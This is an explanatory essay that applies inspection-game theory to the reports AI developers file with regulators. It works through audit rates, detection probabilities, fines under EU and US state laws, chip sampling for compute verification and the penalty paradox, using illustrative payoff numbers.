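# Designing audit and inspection thresholds for AI developers who may report strategically

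## What does the overseer decide, and why might a developer misreport?

Governments have begun to require companies that build advanced AI models to report how much computing power went into training, what the models can do, how the companies guard against misuse, and what has gone wrong. The overseer, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or an independent auditor, receives these reports and decides which to check. It has the staff to check only some of them, and the companies know this. Audit design means choosing which reports to check, how often and how strictly, so that a company gains nothing by filing a false report.

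The mathematical tool for this problem is the inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines it as a model in which an inspectorate with limited resources verifies that another party keeps to agreed rules, while that party may have an interest in breaking them. The paper distinguishes this from quality control. Unlike a faulty part on a production line, a company that means to break a rule will pick the moment and the document where it expects nobody to look, so an inspection plan built around the places where faults usually turn up can fail to catch it.

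### A developer with a high-risk model

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and knows from its own tests that the model is high-risk. It must now report the model's risk level to the overseer. If it reports high-risk, it has to put costly safeguards in place and delay the release while competitors sell their models. If it reports low-risk, it can release the model at once.

A misreport is a report that the developer knows to be more favourable to itself than the truth. A company could misreport without inventing a number, for example by leaving out its worst test result or by testing the model without the tools that customers will later attach to it. An honest mistake is not a misreport, though outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

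The EU AI Act creates a similar case. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that it will. The provider may include arguments against classifying the model as one with "systemic risk", the Act's term for this class. The company thus supplies both the fact that triggers the duty and the case against applying it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so the company knows whether its model will meet the threshold well before anyone outside does. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified if it becomes aware of it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art.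 52 AI Act Procedure*, but becoming aware of such a model is harder than designating it.

### What developers report and what an overseer can check

Training compute is one of four main kinds of report. Developers usually report evaluation results and safeguards together. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, before they place a model on the market. The law firm BCLP says the report covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. According to Brookings, California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires developers to publish a transparency report before release that summarises the model's capabilities and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, developers must also send the state an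 assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

Incidents are the fourth kind. California gives developers fifteen days to report one, or twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Under the statutory text on CounselStack, the report must explain why the incident counts as critical, so the developer has to make that judgement first. A developer may therefore misreport an incident by not reporting it at all, which leaves the overseer no document to audit.

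The Californian law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. This lets the state punish a developer for lying, but only if someone detects the lie.

Some claims are much easier to check than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that outsiders could verify today or soon, since large-scale training needs physical chips in physical buildings. But a developer can avoid checks that depend on the hardware's location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Claims about a model's inner workings are among the hardest to check. Many properties are hard even for developers to verify, and the Board judges that current techniques for reading a model's internals cannot reliably settle such claims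 for another party. It concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

An auditor's chance of catching a deficient control depends on both how many controls are examined and how reliable each check is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a text on law and security, gives an example from data protection in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an examined control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any one deficient control is then 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32. The text recommends better detection and better-targeted checks over more auditors. The formula alone doesn't favour either approach, since a perfect check of 8 controls and an 80% check of 10 controls both give 0.40. The recommendation depends on the claim that automated tests improve detection at almost no extra cost. That may be true for data-protection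 controls, but it is less obvious for checking whether a new AI model is dangerous.

Arms control posed the same difficulty in the 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, modeled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use on events such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. The model allowed for the other side tampering with the population the inspector samples. Avenhaus and Krieger consider it probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, trace how the field moved from the test ban to the accounting of nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after 1985 to agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection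 games*, also survey applications to financial auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Inspection games have recently been applied to AI companies too. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), for example, models an auditor and an AI operator who must remove the influence of certain data from a trained model.

### Four quantities called thresholds

"Threshold" can mean four different quantities in this setting, and raising each one has a different effect.

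The overseer's first decision is where to set the trigger line, a published value, such as an amount of training compute or revenue, above which duties or audits apply. This determines whether a developer has to report at all, and raising the line exempts some companies.

The overseer sorts developers' reports using a report cut-off, which is the reported value that separates reports likely to be audited from those left alone. If developers report a danger score and a low score exempts them from the safeguards, the overseer may want to scrutinize low scores most closely. Moving the report cut-off changes which companies face an audit, but not which companies have to report.

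The deterrence rate is the lowest audit probability at which a developer does no better by misreporting than by telling the truth. What the developer stands to gain and lose determines this rate, so the overseer can only set its actual audit rate above or below it.

The alarm level is how far an audit's measurement must differ from a developer's report before the overseer treats the report as false. If an auditor's estimate of training compute is 4% higher than the reported figure, for example, the gap could be due to estimation error. A low alarm level raises the false alarm probability, which is the chance that the overseer treats a true report as false after auditing it. A high alarm level lowers the detection probability, which is the chance that the overseer catches a false report by auditing it.

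### The running example

Any calculation requires numerical values for the outcomes. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, from what they call political parameters, the gains and losses of each side. Technical parameters are enough for planning how to detect a violation already under way, but deterrence also requires the political ones, because whether a company cheats depends on what cheating is worth to it.

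The table gives such numbers, in millions of dollars, for a developer whose model is in fact high-risk. They are illustrative round figures that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of any real company's position.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports honestly | Developer 0, overseer −5 | Developer 0, overseer 0 |
| Developer misreports | Developer −160, overseer −25 | Developer +40, overseer −100 |

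The table measures the developer's gains and losses against what it would have if it were honest, so its 0 already includes the cost of safeguards and delay. The +40 is what the company saves and earns by skipping the safeguards and releasing early. The −160 is the total effect of getting caught, including any fine, the delay it then faces anyway, and the damage to its standing with customers and officials. The table optimistically assumes that an audit leaves an honest developer's payoff at 0, although real audits take up its engineers' time.

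The overseer's payoff is 0 when it leaves an honest report unaudited and −5 when it audits one. The −5 covers the auditors' time, and it can also represent the other reports they might have read instead. Dresher's inspector, for example, paid no fee per inspection but had a limited number of them. The −100 is the average harm the overseer expects when a developer releases a high-risk model without its safeguards. Most such releases might be harmless and a few very bad.

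The overseer's payoff from catching a cheat is −25, which is worse than if the developer had told the truth, because it includes the audit, enforcement and whatever harm occurred before the safeguards went in. More generally, von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls it a standard assumption that both sides prefer legal behaviour to a caught violation, which for the inspector means that the inspection regime has failed. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, by contrast, the auditor's payoff is expected fine revenue minus audit costs, so a caught violation brings in money and an overseer of that kind would have some reason to welcome violations.

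The table assumes that an audit always exposes a false report and never condemns a true one. It also assumes that the overseer decides whether to audit before reading the report, so there is no report cut-off yet. It omits developers whose models really are low-risk, because the truth already gets them the treatment they want. The weakest inputs are probably the +40 and the −160, which are guesses about the developer's gains and losses. By contrast, an overseer can estimate how often its audit methods work by testing them on planted errors.

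### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

Each number in the table is a payoff, which is the value of an outcome to one player, counting everything that player cares about. A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the other player does.

If the overseer always audits, the developer's best response is to report honestly, since 0 is better than −160. But if the developer is always honest, the overseer does better to stop auditing and save 5. With no audits, the developer's best response is to misreport and gain 40. If the developer always misreports, the overseer prefers to audit, because −25 is better than −100, and the cycle starts again. So none of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. Von Stengel finds the same cycle at every stage of his model where the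 inspector still has inspections left but too few to cover all the remaining periods.

The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. A coin game shows how to find those probabilities. Two players each lay down a coin, showing heads or tails, without seeing the other's. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so each player chooses at random and shows heads half the time. Heads and tails then earn the matcher the same on average, and the equation stating this is called an indifference condition.

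Each player's probabilities in equilibrium depend only on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the matcher's prize for two heads rises from 1 to 7 and the opponent's payoffs stay the same. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent shows heads. Heads then earns the matcher 7*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, and tails earns (1 − *q*) − *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/5, so the opponent shows heads one fifth of the time instead of half. The matcher still plays heads half the time, despite the larger prize, because the opponent's payoffs haven't changed and those odds keep the opponent indifferent between heads and tails.

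Likewise, the audit probability that leaves the developer indifferent between telling the truth and misreporting depends on the developer's figures of 40 and 160, not on the harm of 100 to the overseer. An overseer can carry out a mixed strategy simply by drawing a set share of the reports by lot. It is harder to imagine a company deciding at random whether to lie, so the developer's probability is easier to read as the share of developers in the same position who misreport.

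Unlike the original coin game, the audit game is not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is not always an equal loss to the other. If the overseer audits, misreporting instead of reporting honestly lowers the developer's payoff from 0 to −160 and the overseer's from −5 to −25. Both sides therefore have an interest in avoiding an audited misreport, whereas players of a zero-sum game never share an interest in avoiding an outcome.

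So far, each side has chosen without knowing the other's choice. An overseer might instead publish its audit policy first. Commitment is the ability to announce such a policy and be believed, and von Stengel shows that it raises the inspector's payoff in his model. But being believed is difficult. If the announcement works and every developer reports honestly, each audit costs the overseer 5 and finds nothing. The overseer would then save money by quietly skipping some audits, and developers can work that out.

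## How often must the overseer audit before misreporting stops paying?

In the running example, honesty is worth 0 to the developer, and a misreport is worth +40 without an audit and −160 with one. If the overseer audits with probability *p*, a misreport is worth this much on average, in millions of dollars:

(1 − *p*) × 40 − *p* × 160

Setting this equal to 0, the payoff of honesty, gives 40 = 200*p*, so the deterrence rate is 0.2. On average, misreporting earns the developer 10 million if the overseer audits 15% of reports and costs it 10 million if the overseer audits 25%. At 20% the developer is indifferent, so the overseer should audit slightly more often than that.

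The same steps work for any developer. Let *g* be its gain from a misreport that nobody audits and *f* its loss from one that the overseer catches, both measured against honesty. Then (1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* = 0, which rearranges to

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *f*)

The deterrence rate depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is the same for a developer that could gain 4 or lose 16 as for one that could gain 400 or lose 1,600.

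The required audit rate rises only slightly when it accounts for what an audit costs an honest developer. If each audit took 5 million of staff time, the rate would be 40/195, or about 0.205. Misjudging the developer's gain from misreporting matters more. If the overseer audits 20% of reports but the true gain is 80 million, a misreport earns 32 million on average, and the overseer should be auditing a third of reports.

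An overseer can allow for such errors by auditing more than its best guess requires. At 5 million an audit, raising the audit rate from 20% to 30% costs an extra 0.5 million per report and deters developers who would gain up to about 69 million from misreporting. A single unaudited misreport costs the overseer 100 million, so the margin is cheap, provided the overseer actually carries out the extra audits.

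### Audits that miss a false report

Suppose now that an audit of a false report exposes it only with detection probability *d*. The overseer catches a misreport with probability *pd*, the chance that it audits multiplied by the chance that the audit works. Putting *pd* in place of *p* gives

*p* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *f*))

In the running example, the deterrence rate doubles to 0.4 if an audit catches a false report only half the time. The auditor in the earlier data-protection example had a 0.32 chance of catching any one deficient control and would have to audit 62.5% of reports. At *d* = 0.2 the overseer must audit every report. Below that, even auditing every report would expose too few false ones to deter misreporting, so the overseer must find better tests or impose a larger loss. With *d* = 0.1 and an audit of every report, the loss would have to be 360 million instead of 160 million.

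An overseer can raise *d* by running several tests in each audit. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, the auditor runs several independent tests and declares the operator non-compliant if any of them fails. If each test exposes a false report with probability 0.2, four independent tests do so with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, and the deterrence rate falls from 1 to about 0.34. These figures don't hold if the tests share a weakness, because a developer that has trained its model to underperform on one test of a dangerous skill has probably affected the other three as well. Each added test also raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a true report.

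The developer also influences *d* through the size of its lie. In the same paper, an operator who does less of the required work is easier to detect, so small misreports can be harder to deter than large ones. Suppose a developer could gain 10 million by overstating its safeguards slightly, with a 0.1 chance that an audit notices, or 40 million by overstating them grossly, with a 0.5 chance. If it loses 160 million if caught in either case, the deterrence rate is 0.59 for the slight misreport and 0.4 for the gross one. An overseer that calculates the rate only for the worst lie it can imagine may audit too rarely to deter smaller ones.

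### How many records to check

An audit rarely covers everything behind a report, so the size of the sample partly determines *d*. Suppose a developer's report rests on *N* records, of which *r* are false, and the auditor draws *n* of them at random. If the auditor recognises any false record it sees, it misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. To keep that probability down to *b*, it needs a sample of about

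*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*r*))

If 50 of 1,000 records are false and the overseer wants a 90% chance of finding at least one, *b* is 0.1 and the sample is about 45 records. Avenhaus and Krieger's exact formula for drawing without replacement gives 44. The approximation slightly overestimates the sample needed but is much easier to use.

The sample needed rises steeply as the number of false records falls. The auditor must check about 370 records if 5 are false, and 900 if only one is. A developer that understands this will falsify as few records as it needs to, perhaps only the one test in which the model gave real help with a weapon. The auditor should therefore set *r* to the smallest number of false records that would make a misreport worthwhile, not to the number it expects to find.

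Nuclear inspectors face the case of *r* = 1. Avenhaus and Krieger describe European stores of spent reactor fuel in sealed casks, where a single fuel element contains roughly enough plutonium to raise concern about a weapon. Inspectors therefore need to detect even one broken seal, and to have a 90% chance of finding it among 100 casks, they have to check 90.

The sampling formula also helps the overseer choose between frequent and thorough audits. Take 100 reports with 1,000 records each, and assume that a misreport requires 50 false records. The overseer in the running example needs *pd* to be at least 0.2. It could check 45 records in each of about 22 reports, roughly 1,000 records in all, or 5 records in every report, 500 in all. The second option takes half as many checks because the first few records in a sample add the most to the chance of detection. However, it requires arranging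 access for 100 visits instead of 22.

Light audits lose this advantage where one false item is enough. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many seals inspectors must check in a store of 100 casks to discover tampering within six months on average. They can make one inspection of 84 seals between the annual inventories, two of 50 seals each, or three of 46 each. The single inspection requires the fewest checks in total. But at five minutes a seal it takes seven hours, and inspectors have only two or three hours for seals in a one-day visit, so the cheapest plan also depends on the cost of an overnight stay.

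### Sampling AI chips

Early proposals for checking reports of training compute used the same reasoning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips save a fingerprint of the model in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's records of its training runs. A large run uses many chips, and one unexplained fingerprint is enough to expose it.

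The number of chips to inspect depends on the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the training run. That chance is the share of the developer's chips that worked on the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint during the period under inspection. Shavit's example is a run the size of Google's 2022 PaLM model, which would occupy 82 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips and each saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, inspectors need to examine just under 3,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run of about 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Californian, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply, they need to examine only 60, because a larger run leaves evidence on more chips.

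Shavit's 2023 estimate for the whole world assumes 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips. The estimate leaves out hundreds of thousands of older chips that lack the necessary security features, and it assumes that chip owners cannot hide their purchases.

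Shavit bases the 90% target on convention, without calculating what a developer gains or loses. He assumes a developer will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Under the deterrence formula, catching 90% of violations is enough whenever the loss is at least one ninth of the gain. The developer in the running example has four times as much to lose as to gain, so catching 20% of violations would be enough.

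Later proposals have added to the physical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors test a few randomly selected chips from the factory to confirm that they have the monitoring features in the approved design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification, including inspections for undeclared clusters, since a sample drawn from declared chips cannot catch a training run on hidden ones. It also notes that better sampling would not help if developers could train a dangerous model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, because checks on AI chips would miss it. Experts also disagree about whether chips can carry trustworthy monitoring at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

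### What the legal penalties imply

Real penalties can replace the illustrative loss of 160 million. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. This maximum applies to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as to breaking the Act's other rules.

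The American caps are much lower. California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), the penalty section of Senate Bill 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (signed July 2026) both allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

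The table gives the deterrence rate for two sizes of gain, in the currency of each fine. These rates hold if the developer receives the maximum fine, audits always expose a false report, and a developer loses its whole gain if caught.

| Maximum fine | Gain of 40 million | Gain of 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.930 | 0.993 |
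| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | 0.727 | 0.964 |
| €1.2 billion (EU, turnover of €40 billion) | 0.032 | 0.25 |

For a large company in the EU, the deterrence rate depends on the gain from misreporting as a share of turnover. The rate is 0.25 for a gain of 1% of turnover, 0.5 for 3%, and 0.77 for 10%. The American caps hardly depend on the company's size, and the laws' main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

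The timing of an audit can matter as much as its frequency. An audit before release can stop the developer from profiting at all, but an audit a year later may find that it has already made its sales, so it is optimistic to assume that a caught developer loses its gain. If the developer keeps the whole gain and only pays a fine *F*, a misreport earns *g* − *pdF* on average, and the deterrence rate becomes *g*/(*dF*). For a gain of €400 million, the €1.2 billion fine then requires a rate of 0.33 instead of 0.25. A fine smaller than the gain no longer deters at any audit rate, which rules out every fine in the table except the €1.2 billion one.

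The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, so *p* is in effect 1. If a developer gains $40 million by misreporting and the fine is $1 million, the auditor would still have to catch a misreport with probability 0.976 to make it unprofitable, which seems out of reach for claims about what a new model can do.

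The state's $1 million fine, however, is less than 1% of the $160 million loss in the running example. The rest would have to come from delay, lost customers and distrustful officials, and those losses depend on other people finding out. An Illinois developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. For a company that sells to banks and governments, publication may well be a stronger deterrent than the fine, though nobody can yet measure the effect. The Act also allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information, but this applies to a registration statement about the company's owners and addresses, and a full year of it comes to $365,000.

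### High fines and rare audits

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that fines and enforcement can substitute for each other. Audits use up skilled people's time, whereas a fine only transfers money. Society can therefore save resources and keep the same deterrence by raising the fine and auditing less.

In the running example, raising the developer's loss from 160 million to 360 million halves the deterrence rate from 0.2 to 0.1. Raising the loss to 3,960 million lowers the rate to 0.01. If each audit costs 5 million, the average audit cost per report falls from 1 million to 0.5 million and then to 0.05 million. Just over half of the total saving comes from the first, fairly moderate increase, while the second makes the loss eleven times larger to save another 0.45 million per report.

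Avenhaus and Krieger find a similar trade-off in a model where a violator profits every quarter until an inspector notices. An inspection at the end of the year always exposes the violation, and the inspector may also make one earlier visit, on any of three dates. To deter violations, the penalty has to exceed about 1.8 quarters' profit if the earlier visit never misses a violation, and about 2.7 quarters' profit if it misses half the time. A penalty 45% larger thus makes up for halving the visit's reliability.

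One limit on Becker's argument is the legal cap on fines. An overseer cannot audit less often than the maximum fine allows and still deter misreporting, and it may not be able to count on imposing the maximum. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. If it imposed a quarter of the €1.2 billion maximum, the audit rate needed to deter misreporting that gains a developer €400 million would rise from 0.25 to 0.57. The EU's Court of Justice may also reduce or cancel a fine.

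Proportionate fines have advantages besides fairness to the guilty. Article 101 covers negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, and audits sometimes wrongly flag true reports, so very large fines would fall on some companies that had not lied. If every misreport brought the same very large fine, a developer that had already slightly misreported one result would have little reason not to hide dangerous results too.

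A company also cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the running example is a start-up with only 60 million to lose, its deterrence rate is 40/100, or 0.4, even if the statute allows a fine of billions. The EU ties its maximum fine to turnover, which reflects a company's size but not always its wealth. For a developer with large investments and few sales, the maximum may be the €15 million floor, even though a successful launch could be worth hundreds of millions.

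The inspected parties also have different gains and losses, so one combination of fine and audit rate cannot suit them all. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether a single detection probability could represent the incentives of several states. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators who wanted a single probability were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

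Fines cannot offset every gain from misreporting. No court has the power to take away the advantage a government gains by secretly training a military model. A company that releases a dangerous model early may establish itself in the market for years, and Shavit points out that others may copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) undetected. The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, a thousand times its fine for a first violation. When the possible harm is this large, an overseer has more reason to prevent the violation than to set a fine for it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this approach. At declared chip clusters, it provides for continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used, rather than sampling, and it requires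 operators to switch the chips off where verification cannot give enough assurance.

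## What happens if the overseer cannot commit to its audits?

An overseer that cannot commit to the audit rate that deters misreporting will be tempted to audit less, because auditing honest developers costs money and finds nothing. If it stops auditing, developers will again benefit from misreporting, so the only equilibrium has both sides using mixed strategies.

In this equilibrium, the overseer audits at the deterrence rate of 0.2, and the developer misreports with a probability *m* that leaves the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. An audit costs the overseer 5(1 − *m*) + 25*m* million on average, and not auditing costs it 100*m* million. The two are equal when 5 = 80*m*, so *m* is 0.0625. The overseer then loses 6.25 million per report on average, whether it audits or not.

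At any other value of *m*, the overseer would clearly prefer either auditing or not auditing. If 3% of developers misreported, an audit would cost it 5.6 million on average and no audit would cost 3 million, so it would stop auditing. If 10% misreported, an audit would cost 7 million on average and no audit would cost 10 million, so it would audit everyone.

Suppose 1,600 developers with high-risk models file reports. In equilibrium, 100 of them misreport, and the overseer catches 20. Its total loss is 10 billion, of which 8 billion comes from the 80 misreports it misses. If the overseer could commit to auditing slightly more than 20% of reports, all the developers would report honestly, and its loss would fall to about 1.6 billion.

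Game theorists call this a simultaneous-move game because neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The term applies even if the developer files its report months before any audit.

### The penalty paradox

The same calculation works for other figures. Let *c* be the cost of an audit, *h* the harm from a misreport that nobody audits, and *k* what a caught misreport costs the overseer apart from the audit itself. In the running example these are 5, 100 and 20. The overseer is indifferent when *c* + *mk* = *mh*, which gives

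*m* = *c* / (*h* − *k*)

This formula contains none of the developer's payoffs, so a larger fine does not reduce misreporting in equilibrium. Similarly, the formula for the deterrence rate, *g*/(*g* + *f*), contains none of the overseer's payoffs.

Suppose the government doubles the developer's loss from getting caught, from 160 million to 320 million. If the overseer kept auditing 20% of reports, a misreport would lose the developer 32 million on average, so all developers would report honestly. But the overseer would then be paying for audits that find nothing, so it would audit less. It could cut audits to 40/360, or 11.1%, of reports before misreporting became profitable again. At that rate, developers are again indifferent between honest reporting and misreporting, and the overseer is willing to keep auditing only if 6.25% of them misreport, the same share as before.

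The higher fine also leaves the overseer's average loss unchanged at 6.25 million, because the overseer carries out fewer audits but misses more of the false reports. The policy would appear to have worked to someone who looked only at the audit budget, since spending on audits falls.

The table compares several changes to the running example, each made on its own. Payoffs are in millions of dollars.

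| Change | Audit probability | Misreport probability | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 6.25 |
| Developer's loss if caught rises from 160 to 320 | 0.111 | 0.0625 | 6.25 |
| Honest developers receive a reward worth 20 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 6.25 |
| An audit costs 2 instead of 5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| An unaudited misreport costs the overseer 200 instead of 100 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 5.56 |
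| Audits expose only half of false reports | 0.4 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

When an audit costs 2 million, a caught misreport costs the overseer 22 million instead of 25 million, and misreporting falls from 6.25% to 2.5%. The overseer audits no more often than before, but developers know that it would step up its audits at a smaller sign of trouble. In the last row, weaker tests raise both the audit rate and the misreporting rate. With detection probability *d*, the misreport probability is *c*/(*d*(*h* − *k*)). Unlike larger fines, better tests therefore lower both rates.

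The political scientist George Tsebelis made the paradox well known in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The person without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather doesn't depend on who goes out, but the driver can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, because the police patrol more when people speed and less when they don't. Tsebelis calls treating an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

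In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) criticises Becker and other economists for assuming that society picks the audit rate. Becker's case for high fines and rare audits depends on this assumption, but in Tsebelis's game the police pick the rate to suit themselves. Heavier penalties then lead to less policing and the same amount of crime. Tsebelis finds that rewards for obeying the law have the same effect, and he applies the argument to regulated industries, where larger fines change how often the agency enforces the rules but not how often firms break them. To change the firms' behaviour, a government has to change the agency's payoffs.

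### Where the paradox breaks down

The paradox assumes that the fine is already large enough to deter a developer who expects an audit. If a developer profits even when caught, it will always misreport, and the overseer will always audit. None of the American maximum fines, for example, can deter a developer that gains €400 million from a misreport and keeps the gain. With the overseer's payoffs from the running example, raising a fine from just below the gain to just above it would cut misreporting from 100% to 6.25%. Further increases would not reduce it. Tsebelis notes that his result does not apply to firms that would break the rules anyway and take their chances in court.

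Tsebelis's result also assumes that the overseer has enough staff to audit at the deterrence rate and limits its audits by choice. Suppose the overseer in the running example can audit at most 15% of reports. A misreport then earns 10 million on average, so every developer misreports, and the overseer loses 88.75 million per report despite auditing as much as it can. If the government doubles a caught developer's loss to 320 million, the deterrence rate falls to 11.1%, which the overseer can manage, and only 6.25% of developers misreport. Higher fines could therefore matter a great deal for a new and understaffed AI regulator.

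The economist Gordon Tullock argues in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime* (1995) that the police in Tsebelis's model could undo the legislature's decisions only if nobody supervised them, and that police are in fact supervised. If a legislature fixes the number of audits, as Illinois does by requiring one every year, the overseer can't respond to a higher fine by auditing fewer companies, and the fine deters as Becker expected. However, a legislature can count audits more easily than it can judge how thorough they are. An auditor who must visit every year may still save effort by checking 5 records instead of 45.

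Other critics questioned the form of the game. In the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argued that the two sides play repeatedly, not once, and Peter Ordeshook objected to reducing law enforcement to a game between two players. Bianco's point seems particularly relevant to AI oversight, where a few developers deal with the same overseer for years. An overseer that expects to deal with them again has a reason to keep auditing even when it finds nothing, because they will notice if it stops.

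Tsebelis had tried to anticipate some of these objections. In his 1989 paper, he claims that the same probabilities result if the players merely adapt, switching after each round to whichever action had the higher payoff, and also if each player is unsure of the other's payoffs. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reports the same result for two further models, one with uncertainty on both sides and one with more than two strategies. But the adaptive version does not answer the point about an overseer that looks ahead, because a player that copies what worked last time isn't trying to build a reputation.

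In the version with several strategies, however, Tsebelis shows that changing a player's payoffs may also change which actions that player mixes between. A larger fine for one kind of misreport could therefore lead developers to abandon it and mix between honesty and another kind. For example, they might stop inventing test results and start leaving out bad ones. Whether the overseer gains depends on which kind does more harm.

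Tsebelis's claim that the equilibrium stays the same if the police choose their patrol rate first is harder to accept, because it assumes that the police can go back on their choice. He argues that at any rate above the equilibrium one, the public stops offending and the police then want to patrol less. But if the police are bound by their choice, they can patrol slightly more than the equilibrium rate and offending stops altogether. He makes the same claim for games in which the possible offender moves first, such as when a country decides whether to break a rule before another decides whether to impose sanctions. This too fails if the second player can see what the first has done. An overseer that could tell false reports from true ones at no cost would audit only the false ones, so no developer would file one. The paradox therefore requires an overseer that is uncertain whether the report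 is true and has made no binding promise about its audits.

A further objection is that the formula holds the overseer's payoffs fixed when the fine changes. In practice, a large fine may lead a company to fight the case for years, which raises the overseer's costs. If doubling the fine raised the overseer's cost from a caught misreport from 25 million to 35 million, misreporting would rise from 6.25% to 7.1%. An overseer that kept the money from fines would have more reason to audit, and misreporting would fall. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) breaks down the payoffs in Tsebelis's game and rebuilds them from empirical studies of crime. He concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. An earlier version of the paper, which drew mainly on British research, adds that harsher punishment is less certain to reduce offending than crime prevention is.

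These objections limit the paradox but don't remove it. An overseer with spare staff and discretion over its audits may well respond to higher fines by auditing less, so a legislature that raises fines would be wise to set the amount of auditing at the same time.

### What a misreport probability means for a company

In *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015) model one inspector and a large population of people who may break the rules. They interpret the probability of a perfect inspection as the share of the population inspected. A company's probability of misreporting is harder to interpret, since probably no chief executive decides at random whether to lie to the regulator.

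The probability may instead reflect differences between companies. Suppose developers' gains from a misreport are spread evenly between 30 million and 50 million, and each would lose 160 million if caught. At any audit rate, the developers with the most to gain misreport and the others do not, so nobody needs to randomise. The overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 6.25% of developers misreport, namely those who would gain more than 48.75 million. To make a developer with exactly that gain indifferent between misreporting and reporting honestly, the overseer has to audit 48.75/208.75, or about 23.4%, of reports.

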